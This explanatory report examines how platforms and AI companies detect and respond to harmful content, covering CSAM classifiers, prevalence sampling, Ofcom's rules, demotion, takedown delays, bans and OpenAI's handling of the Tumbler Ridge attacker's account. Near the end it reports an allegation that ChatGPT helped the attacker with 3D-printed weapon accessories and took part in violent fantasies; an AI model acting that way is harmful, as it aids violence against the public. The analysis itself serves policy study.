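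That is an impressive result from one set of leads, but it doesn't show how much abuse Lantern misses. Lantern won't match an abuser who has a new phone and email address, or one who uses only services outside the programme. Shared signals can also spread mistakes. Google wrongly treated the father in San Francisco as an abuser, and if other companies had accepted Google's verdict without checking, he could have lost his accounts there too. The Tech Coalition therefore describes signals as clues that need investigation.

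OpenAI has started taking part in Lantern, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Such cooperation between AI companies and platforms could close a gap in the deepfake example, where the boy loses his social media account but keeps access to the image tool because nobody tells its maker.

### How AI companies look for misuse

AI companies use much the same methods as platforms. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes hash matching for known images, Thorn's classifier for new ones and the use of OpenAI's own models to detect possible abuse. OpenAI's child-safety team reports the CSAM it finds to NCMEC. After detecting harm, a company may still have to decide whom to tell, a problem that became prominent after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

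Some companies also publish cases of misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot that used Claude and other models to help with romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Other companies can learn from such cases which tricks to look for. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and readers can't tell whether 40 networks are most of those misusing OpenAI's services or a small fraction.

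Counts of reports to NCMEC have a similar problem. Wired reported that OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Abuse may have risen, but OpenAI also had many more users, more ways for them to upload images and more capacity to review what it found.

### OpenAI's detection tool

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects possible CSAM, including AI-generated images, and is free for approved organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the classifier and also covers warnings in ChatGPT, resources for developers and support for police investigators.

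According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive (an invented share), the new one would flag 520 to find about 200. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check, but the miss rate would stay about the same, and the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

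Early partners also tested the classifier. At fal, which hosts AI models for making images and video, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That share would probably be lower on a family photo service, where abuse is rarer. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a miss rate of 10 per cent for that kind of material only. The SafetyKit figure is a share of abusive images, whereas the fal figure is a share of flags, so the two are not directly comparable.

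The classifier also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI calls it the first broadly available classifier to do so, although in August Brooks (2026), who heads Google's work on children and families, had announced a system for tagging AI-generated CSAM. The signal could help police decide which images may show a child in immediate danger. But it can't rule out that a real child is involved, because people also make such images from photographs of real children.

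OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how it trained and tested the classifier, how results differ across demographic groups, and what the known limitations are. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome this because platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers for new abuse images. Without error figures, a platform can't choose a sensible threshold or work out how many reviewers it needs. Two of the five authors, Camille François and Juliet Shen, helped set up ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools and helps distribute the classifier. Their interest is a reason to want tests by people who had no part in the release, though it doesn't weaken the argument for publishing error rates.

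To get access, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (ROOST, 2026) says that ROOST's own program, Coop, is the only free tool that does both. Coop removes the software cost for a small company, but a person still has to review the images.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to prohibit child sexual exploitation in their rules, give users a way to report it, and start without waiting for every tool to be ready. In ChatGPT, a user who tries to find abusive material now gets a warning that explains the consequences and where to get help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses access to everything except specialist support for 24 hours.

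### Counting what a platform did not find

Platforms often publish their proactive detection rate, the share of removed posts that they found before anyone reported them. Suppose people post 1,000 harmful items and the platform removes 100 of them, 98 before any report. It can truthfully announce a proactive rate of 98 per cent, although it has missed 900 items.

The rate can even improve when the platform gets worse. If the company hides the report button and nobody can find it, the company loses the two removals that came from reports. It now removes 98 items, all proactively, and its rate rises to 100 per cent.

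Random sampling corrects this by including posts that nobody has flagged. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items were among a million posts. After the removals, the platform picks 10,000 of the remaining posts at random and has reviewers label them all. On average they will find nine harmful ones, which implies about 900 on the whole platform. Together with the 100 removals, this gives an estimated total of 1,000 and a miss rate of 90 per cent. Because nine is a small number, the true number of remaining harmful items could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 1,700, but even at 400 the platform would have missed 80 per cent.

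Many platforms sample views instead of posts, because a post that a million people see usually matters more than one that nobody opens. They use the sample to estimate the share of views that went to content that broke the rules. Facebook and Instagram call this share prevalence, and YouTube and Snap call it the violative view rate. YouTube put its rate at 16 to 18 views in 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020. On a service with a billion views a day, 17 in 10,000 would be 1.7 million views a day.

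Prevalence also has weaknesses. Reviewers apply the platform's own rules, so a company can reduce the figure by loosening those rules. The average doesn't show whether harmful views are spread across many users or concentrated among a few vulnerable teenagers. Measuring very rare harms takes huge samples. If 1 view in 10 million shows child abuse, a sample of 10,000 views will almost always contain none. The platform can sample more of the posts a classifier scores highly and correct for this afterwards, but it still needs to sample low-scoring posts to find harm the classifier missed.

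In February 2026 Ofcom demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X on how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and on how many users had seen harmful content. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom wanted the figures to judge whether the new rules work. X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator, and Meta said it had no clearly defined purpose. The High Court dismissed the companies' challenge on 30 October, according to *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026). The burden may be real, but Ofcom can't tell whether the rules work from removals alone. *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the share of British children who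 encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the child-safety duties, which removal counts could not have shown.

### X's first report to Ofcom

X's dealings with Ofcom show how a company can meet its targets and still leave doubts about its safety net. Ofcom (2026) heard from organisations that had alerted X to suspected illegal hate and terrorist content but could not tell whether X had received their reports or acted on them. News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026) reported that in May 2026 X promised to review such reports from British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. X also agreed to consult experts on its reporting systems and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

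Ofcom published its response to the first quarterly report on 14 October. According to X's own figures, it had met both targets. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, an Italian account of the update, adds that Ofcom will check the figures with its own tests. Ofcom still had doubts about how effectively X removes illegal hate and terrorist content, and it had received mixed feedback on the company's work with outside experts.

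The targets measure only how fast X reviews what people report, so posts that nobody reports don't count. They also allow long waits. If moderators deal with 85 out of 100 reports after 10 hours, the other 15 can take more than four days each and the average will still be 24 hours. A wrong decision made within an hour improves the figures as much as a right one.

Outside tests can fill some of these gaps. In a separate investigation of X and its chatbot Grok, Ofcom planned to test the services with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Such tests don't depend on the company's figures, but a few test accounts can't measure how common harm is across a whole platform.

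### Encrypted messages and scanning on phones

When messages are end-to-end encrypted, a platform can't sample them at random or run classifiers on them on its servers. User reports still work, since somebody in the chat can pass messages on. When a WhatsApp user reports a contact, the app sends the company up to five of that contact's recent messages. Platforms may also see group names, profile pictures and some patterns of contact.

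Some campaigners want client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a picture before the app encrypts it. Supporters argue that nothing else can find abuse material shared in encrypted chats. User reports are a poor substitute when everyone in the group wants the material and the child in the picture isn't in the chat to report it.

Security researchers and privacy campaigners reply that scanning on the phone breaks the promise of encryption, which is that only the people in the conversation can examine it. Journalists' sources and people hiding from violent partners rely on that promise. Software that looks for abuse images today could look for political ones tomorrow if a government changed the list, and users would have no easy way to tell. Mistakes also add up. If people send 10 billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million, it flags 10,000 harmless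 pictures every day. (These figures are invented.)

AI-generated images make this harder, because detecting new images would require a classifier on the phone, which would wrongly flag more private family photographs than hash matching does. Determined abusers could also study the software on their own phones, where they could test it unseen and as often as they liked, or switch to an app without it.

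Apple announced a scanning system for photographs in 2021 and dropped it in 2022 after heavy criticism. In Britain, Ofcom said on 16 November 2026 that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that if Parliament approves Ofcom's new rules, large platforms will have to search for both known and new CSAM from February 2027, but only in content that users share publicly. In encrypted services, a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a police report supports. Ofcom acknowledges that even this may interfere significantly with privacy, since some members may know nothing about the abuse.

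Ofcom also dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud, because it was highly confident only in tools for detecting CSAM images. It has not permanently ruled out scanning on phones. Another part of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for that software came into force in September 2026, but Ofcom has not yet announced that any tool meets them.

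## Slowing and removing harmful content

Platforms often can't tell right away whether a suspicious post breaks a rule. A moderator may need a translator, a lawyer or information about the people shown in the post, which keeps getting views in the meantime. Short of removing the post, a platform can remind users to think before sharing it, label it, show it to fewer people, or limit its spread until someone has checked it. Mistakes with these measures do less damage than mistaken removals, so platforms can use them earlier and on weaker evidence.

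The milder measures suit public posts that spread through feeds. They do almost nothing for a girl shown in a sexual deepfake in a class group chat, because the image reaches most of the class without any recommendation.

### Prompts and labels

An accuracy prompt reminds users that accuracy matters without judging any particular post, so the platform doesn't have to find the falsehoods first. The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which promotes evidence-based platform design, considers the evidence for prompts convincing, mainly because of field experiments on Facebook and Twitter. Researchers showed people ads about accuracy, and seeing them reduced resharing of misinformation by about 6 per cent.

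Prompts look more effective in surveys. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested them on people who had just said they would share a false post. After a prompt of a kind already in use, 22 per cent changed their minds, and after one meant to distract them, 34 per cent did. But changing an answer in a survey is easy, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped for. The 6 per cent is probably a better guide to what a platform would achieve.

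Somebody has to check a post before it can be labelled. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, and a note appears only when a diverse group of them finds it helpful. According to the Prosocial Design Network, two research teams found that retweets of a post fell by 50 to 60 per cent once it had a note. On average, however, 80 per cent of the retweets had already happened by then, so total resharing fell by only about 10 per cent. If notes arrived when half the retweets were still to come, they would prevent 25 to 30 per cent of all retweets.

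Fact-checkers' labels face the same delay, and they may lead some readers to assume that unlabelled posts are true.

### Showing a post to fewer people

Demotion means ranking a post lower in people's feeds. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes how networks demote flagged posts while reviewers verify them, and sometimes make them harder to forward. Filtering goes further and hides the post unless the user asks to see it.

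The best field evidence on filtering comes from Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only if a member had reported it and a model had then scored it as likely to break the rules. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12 per cent, probably because most people who saw a comment had read it before anyone reported it.

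In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people published them and hid those with high scores. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent, and members with the filter saw about 70 per cent fewer offensive comments than members without it. The two trials used different classifiers and covered different parts of the site, so filtering sooner after publication may not explain the whole difference between their results, but it must explain a lot of it.

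Neither filter changed members' behaviour. Those with a filter visited as often, read as much and wrote as many offensive posts as those without one. This should reassure companies that fear losing visitors, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that filtering offensive posts would make people kinder. Behaviour may not have changed because there was little to filter. Over 60 days, members without a filter saw only about one offensive post for every 12 members. However, the researchers also found no change among members who had seen offensive content before the trial.

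Grüning and Katsaros offer another explanation, which is that nobody told users what had happened to their posts. In an earlier study on Facebook, people became less likely to post similar comments after the company removed theirs and notified them, while silently hiding comments had no such effect. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), a more recent field experiment, also supports the idea that speaking to people can have effects that quietly hiding their posts does not.

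Changing the whole feed has more complicated effects. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a researcher switched off personalised recommendations for some users of a social platform. The users previously most exposed to toxic posts saw fewer of them and shared fewer, with sharing falling by about 7 per cent for every 10 per cent fall in exposure. But the users previously least exposed saw more toxic posts, because personalisation had been keeping such posts away from them, though they did not start sharing more.

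A recommender system also adapts to any change in the feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most 1 in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2 per cent that week, and use at night rose by nearly 15 per cent. A platform that demotes one type of post therefore needs to check what people see instead and how long they watch.

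In June 2025, the UK's regulator, Ofcom, proposed that platforms stop recommending material that showed signs of being illegal until somebody had reviewed it, as DIGIT reported. The version that went to Parliament in November 2026 is narrower. Murray (2026) says in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that it will protect children from suspected illegal content in their recommended feeds while that content is being assessed, but does not mention adults' feeds.

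### Virality circuit breakers

A virality circuit breaker temporarily limits the spread of fast-growing content. The platform chooses a trigger, such as 1,000 shares in an hour. When a post reaches it, the software stops recommending the post and sends it to a moderator, who either lifts the limit or takes further action. This lets moderators spend their time on the few posts that are about to reach a lot of people.

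The difficulty is where to set the trigger. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) simulated a breaker that stopped any post at a fixed number of engagements (likes, comments and shares) until a moderator approved it. A limit of 100 produced a lasting fall in engagement with anti-vaccine posts, but limits of 500 and 1,000 did not. The paper concluded that reviewing every post with 100 engagements would probably be too much work on a platform of Facebook's size.

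AI-generated text makes this kind of limit easier to avoid. If a campaigner has a chatbot write 1,000 versions of one false claim and each gets 90 engagements, the claim gets 90,000 engagements without the breaker stopping a single post. Notes and fact-checks have the same problem unless software can recognise that 1,000 differently worded posts make the same claim.

A breaker could instead measure the growth of a whole topic. This would count all versions of a claim together, but it would also slow down the people correcting it. Accuracy prompts cope better with large numbers of posts because they don't depend on identifying any particular one. None of the experiments described here tested a flood of AI-generated posts, so it is hard to say how well any of these measures would work against one.

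### How long illegal posts stay online

The effect of removing a post depends on how soon the platform does it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay on five platforms throughout 2024. The researchers used a public database to which platforms must submit their moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. Each record gives the date of the post and the date the platform acted. They kept about 513,000 records in which the platform gave illegality as its reason.

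They summarised the delays with a survival curve:

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

P(t) is the share of items still online after time t, and τ (tau) is the mean delay before removal. The formula holds only if an item's chance of removal in the next hour stays the same however long it has been up. If τ is 6 days, the share still online after one day is e^(−1/6), or 85 per cent. If τ is 9 hours, it is e^(−24/9), or 7 per cent.

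| Platform | Records | Mean delay (τ) | Still online after 30 days, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 90% |

The curve fits short delays reasonably well, but more items stay up for a very long time than it predicts, so the real averages are probably worse.

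YouTube's position at the bottom is misleading, however, because about 92 per cent of its records concern copyright, for which the mean delay was 276 days. For hate speech, YouTube's mean delay was 12 days and TikTok's was 10. For content that endangers children, YouTube took 88 days and TikTok took one, a much more worrying difference. The other three platforms did not classify their records well enough for such comparisons.

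The average delay can also be long because a platform is removing old material. YouTube's mean delay for privacy violations was 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. Some of those videos may have had hardly any viewers by the time YouTube removed them.

A short average removal time doesn't show that a platform removes most illegal posts. A post that nobody takes down has no removal date, so it can't appear in the audit. The audit also leaves out nearly everything that platforms remove under their own rules without deciding whether it is illegal. Such decisions make up more than 99 per cent of those in the database.

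Most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the item. Platforms' own reports for 2024 mostly give a median of under 24 hours between a notice and the decision, far less than the delays in the table. Suppose a post stays up for six days and the first report arrives after five and a half. If moderators worked twice as fast, the post would come down only six hours earlier, whereas finding it twice as fast would save almost three days.

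### How much a delay matters

To estimate the effect on users, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, connected in the same way as a sample of real Twitter users. The simulated users posted messages and reshared what they saw, favouring recent, popular and appealing items. The program deleted illegal items at random, at a rate that matched a chosen τ, and the researchers compared the results with runs without deletions.

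Removal reduced the amount of illegal content in feeds, its views and the number of people it reached by 95 to 100 per cent when mean delays were below nine hours. With a mean delay of one day, views and reach fell by about 60 per cent. Beyond 46 days, removal no longer noticeably reduced the amount of illegal content in circulation. Mean delays were longer than a day on all five platforms, and longer than 46 days on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

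These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. The simulated users saw only posts from accounts they followed, whereas real feeds also recommend posts by strangers. Illegal items were also as appealing as legal ones, which may be realistic for a pirated football match, but most people would never reshare CSAM. A removal that comes too late to affect the network can still matter a great deal to someone pictured in the content, for example by keeping a future employer from finding it.

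*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the time of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Most removals were fast in absolute terms, but they came late in a post's life because posts usually get most of their engagement soon after publication. Before they were removed, 61 viral posts had collected 1.7 million engagements, 45 per cent of all engagement with the removed posts from that period.

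### Using several measures together

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, compared most of these measures in one model. Their data covered 10.5 million tweets from 454 events in which a false or misleading story from the 2020 American election spread quickly. They fitted the model to each event, assuming that every new tweet makes the story more visible in proportion to its author's follower count and that attention fades over time. They then changed the model to simulate different measures.

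| Simulated response | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Removing everything about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing everything about the story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Circuit breaker that lowers virality by 10%, after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest package | 53.3% |
| Stronger package | 63.0% |

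The circuit breaker's result looks too good for a 10 per cent reduction because "virality" in this model is a hidden quantity, and the number of new posts grows exponentially with it. If virality multiplies posting by e⁴ (an invented value), lowering it by 10 per cent leaves e³·⁶, which is a third fewer posts, and those missing posts then attract no further ones. A platform that showed a story to 10 per cent fewer people would not necessarily get the same result.

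The first three rows also assume that the platform catches every story. Catching and checking them all within four hours is unrealistic, and the effect is much smaller if the platform acts on only one story in five.

The modest package is closer to what a platform might do. It applies a circuit breaker to 5 per cent of the events after two hours, and two hours later it removes a fifth of those. Prompts reduce sharing by 10 per cent. Accounts that Twitter had already removed stay banned, and verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers are banned after three false stories. The stronger package doubles the reach and strength of the circuit breaker, halves the response times, doubles the effect of the prompts and lowers the follower threshold for the three-strikes rule to 50,000.

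Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that several modest measures together can achieve what no single measure could at a realistic strength. Some of the measures seem to contribute far more than others. Completely stopping the 5 per cent of events that the modest package singles out would reduce total posts by only about 5 per cent on average, so most of the improvement must come from prompts and bans, which work on every story, including those the platform never detects.

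The assumption that prompts achieve a 10 per cent reduction is somewhat generous, since the field experiments found about 6 per cent. In the model, a 5 per cent reduction in sharing leads to 15.2 per cent fewer posts, with a plausible range from 3 to 24 per cent. With prompts of that strength, the modest package would probably achieve less than 53.3 per cent.

The study is a simulation of Twitter in 2020, and nobody has tested the packages on a real platform. It also counts only posts on one service, although users may respond to a restriction by posting screenshots or moving to another site. Its results for removal are less encouraging than those of Truong and colleagues, whose model still showed a reduction of at least 95 per cent with a mean delay of just under nine hours. The two models work differently, but the difference in results may be partly because an election rumour can spread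 most of the way in an afternoon.

### Speed and mistakes

One argument for making early removal compulsory is that it prevents much more harm. France's parliament tried to require it in May 2020 with the Avia law. Platforms would have had 24 hours to remove flagged hate speech that was obviously unlawful, and one hour to remove flagged terrorist propaganda and CSAM. Platforms that missed these deadlines would have faced large fines.

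France's human rights commission had opposed the bill, warning that high fines and short deadlines would push platforms to remove too much content (Library of Congress, 2020). It also objected to leaving legal judgments to algorithms and barely trained moderators, and expected small companies to struggle with the deadlines.

A platform has a financial reason to remove too much if the law fines it for leaving up illegal posts but not for taking down legal ones. Suppose a moderator thinks a post has a 10 per cent chance of being illegal, and the fine for leaving up an illegal post is €1 million. Leaving it up would cost the company €100,000 on average, while removing it would cost almost nothing. The company will therefore remove all such posts, even though nine in ten are legal.

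On 18 June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down the deadlines. It found that the law restricted free expression in a way that was not "necessary, adapted nor proportionate", according to Digital Watch's *French Constitutional Council strikes down Avia Law*. It is often not obvious whether a post is illegal, and the deadlines left platforms no time to wait for a judge. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, only a few parts survived, including a specialist prosecution authority, an observatory for online hate and a simpler procedure for reporting illegal content.

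The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" rather than by a fixed deadline. This allows careful review, but also delay. A fixed deadline is easier to defend when it covers a narrow category of content. American law, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent. Even such a deadline can shorten only the time between a report and removal.

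Slow decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and fast ones can leave illegal posts up as well as remove legal ones. In 2025, the monitoring group digiQ reported illegal hate speech to platforms through channels open to ordinary users. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* gives a median of 41 days for Facebook to assess a report. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80 per cent of the reported content up. When reports went through special channels for expert organisations, platforms removed more than 85 per cent of the illegal content.

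One group ran this test and judged for itself which posts were illegal. The test still casts doubt on TikTok's good result in the takedown audit, which counts only the posts that TikTok removed. Because processing times are so uniform, HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, suspects that TikTok and X automate many of their decisions. It also found that illegal posts often stayed up when they were written in code words, which people understand easily but filters don't.

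Truong and colleagues suggest a compromise in which platforms remove the obvious cases immediately and reduce the visibility of the rest while somebody reviews them properly. This seems sensible, and it would prevent much of the harm that a slow review allows. But demotion can do damage too. If a platform demotes a post about tomorrow's demonstration and restores it two days later, the author loses nearly as much as if the post had been removed. Authors may also never notice a demotion unless the platform tells them, so they may not appeal.

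### When somebody films or streams an attack

During a violent attack, a platform has little time to weigh speed against accuracy. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and that the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. In the next 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies, and its filters blocked 1.2 million of these during upload. The other 300,000 got through, in some cases because people had edited the video or filmed it from another screen.

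Few people saw the original, so removing it sooner would have helped only if doing so had also stopped people from saving it. Most of the work was finding copies. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* recommended that services use hash matching for terrorist content as well as for child sexual abuse material.

A crisis protocol is a plan for such situations that the company writes in advance. In Britain, Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety and is highly likely to result from, or cause, a surge in certain illegal or harmful content. A local emergency can qualify, and so can an event abroad if it endangers people in the UK. The protocol has four main parts:

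1. The company chooses warning signs in advance and uses them to decide whether a crisis is happening or likely.
2. It brings together a temporary team from different departments as soon as it reasonably can.
3. A large service also opens a direct line through which the police can pass on information.
4. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if it is still going on, the company records its key decisions and assesses how well the protocol worked. The regulator can ask for this record.

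The measures are for large services with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or threats, and for services of any size where the risk is high. Ofcom decided on them in June 2026, months before most of its other proposals, though they still had to go through Parliament before taking effect. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives the violent riots after the 2024 Southport murders as an example of what the regulator wants to prevent.

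After the Southport attack, false claims about the attacker's identity spread within hours. A direct line to the police might have given platforms a reliable correction sooner, but only if the police already knew the facts and could legally share them. Moderators would still have had to separate incitement from angry but lawful posts, among far more posts than on a normal day. The protocol doesn't make those decisions easier, but it should save the time a company would otherwise spend working out who is in charge.

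There is little evidence yet of how much difference these plans make. The company also has to notice the crisis before the plan can start, and no viewer reported the Christchurch stream while it was running. DIGIT reported that the regulator's 2025 proposals included a way for users to flag a livestream in which somebody is in immediate physical danger, with human moderators always available to respond. That is expensive for a small service, because keeping even one moderator on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees.

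## Banning users, alerting police and helping people at risk

A user whose post is removed can write another, so platforms also act against accounts. They usually start with a warning, then impose a temporary restriction, such as a week without posting or livestreaming, and finally suspend or permanently ban the account. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first offence, then closes the channel after three strikes within 90 days. Platforms skip the earlier steps for the worst offences, and will normally close an account after a single upload of child sexual abuse material.

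Starting with mild penalties makes sense because many people who break a rule don't do it again. Meta said in 2023 that nearly 80 per cent of Facebook users with few strikes did not break the rules in the next 60 days. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and others may have broken rules without Facebook noticing, so the effect of the penalties is unclear.

### Where banned users go

Much of the research on bans concerns groups. In 2015 Reddit closed two forums, one for mocking fat people and one for racism. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, found that more members of these forums left Reddit altogether than expected. Those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not get noticeably worse. They measured hate speech with a list of words typical of the closed forums, which would have missed any new insults that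 members switched to.

They also could not see what people did after leaving Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites. But members of one, a forum of Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali and colleagues, 2021) traced people suspended from Twitter and Reddit to Gab, a network with very loose rules. They became more active and more toxic there, but had a smaller potential audience.

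Well-known people who are banned from a platform seem to lose audience elsewhere too. A later study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues covered 165 bans of 101 influencers. A year after a ban, Google searches for the person were down by an estimated 63 per cent and views of their Wikipedia page by 43 per cent.

Bans work fairly well against harm that needs a crowd, such as propaganda or organised harassment. They work less well against a man who approaches teenage girls one at a time, because he needs no audience and can start again on any service with messaging. And if banned users form a small, angrier group on an obscure site and one of them is planning violence, fewer people will be there to notice and object.

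### Recognising someone who comes back

When banned people return without much planning, platforms catch them through links to the old account, such as the same phone or payment card. People who plan ahead can get a new phone number very cheaply.

Behaviour is harder to replace. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) compared 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and the one its owner opened next. The new accounts tended to have similar usernames, edit the same pages and write in a similar way. However, the pairs include only people who were caught, and the accounts of more careful evaders are probably less alike. Evaders can also now use AI to rewrite their prose with little effort.

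A banned user also learns that someone has noticed them. If they come back under another name, the platform may no longer be able to track them or connect them to the history that made them look dangerous. This can be a serious problem when someone could be physically harmed, though it matters little with a spammer.

### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and a 39-year-old woman at the secondary school (Royal Canadian Mounted Police [RCMP], 2026), and her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 wounded.

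OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy writes that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral to the police.

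The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some recommended contacting Canadian police. But the company's leaders decided against it. The Next Web credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect it. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

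| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged the first account in June 2025 |
| Human review | Found a breach of the rules; some reviewers also saw a serious danger |
| Ban | Closed the first account |
| Detection of returning users | Missed the second account |
| Referral to police | Did not happen before the attack |

The model may also have failed to refuse harmful requests. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a Mother Jones article alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker with 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting.

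The failures in the table came after the hardest technical step. Software had picked out one user among hundreds of millions, and people had read what she wrote. Banning her took away the chatbot but did not address the danger in a house with guns. Without a referral, anything more OpenAI could do depended on recognising her if she came back.

Requiring that planning be imminent also excludes early cases, where police, doctors and family would have the most time to act. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so a careful reviewer may have been right that nothing was imminent.

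### What the letter changed

O'Leary says OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

The letter also promises a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds. It says ChatGPT will direct people in distress to local help.

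O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which would be before the attack. The letter doesn't date the new criteria themselves, but if they were already in use by then, checking old bans against them might have brought this account up again. Any company that loosens its referral criteria has old decisions, made under the stricter ones, that it could recheck in this way. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked the company to do this for every message it had flagged in the past year.

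### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). By then, survivors and victims' families had filed 37 suits, seven in April and 30 in September, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in April, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026).

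No one can know whether the call would have worked, and even the province says only that it "could" have. For it to work, the police would have had to take the report seriously, find a legal reason to act, and do something that still made a difference eight months later.

Police already knew the attacker. Global News reported that officers had been to the home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health, and had sometimes taken her to hospital under the Mental Health Act. They had also seized guns there about two years earlier, but the lawful owner asked for them back and got them, according to another Global News report. A report from OpenAI might have prompted officers to look at the guns again, or they might have added it to an already long file without acting on it.

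It is also unclear whether a search of the house in June 2025 would have found the main weapon. A few days after the attack, the RCMP said it did not know where the gun came from and had never had it in its possession, Global News reported. The attacker may have obtained it after that summer.

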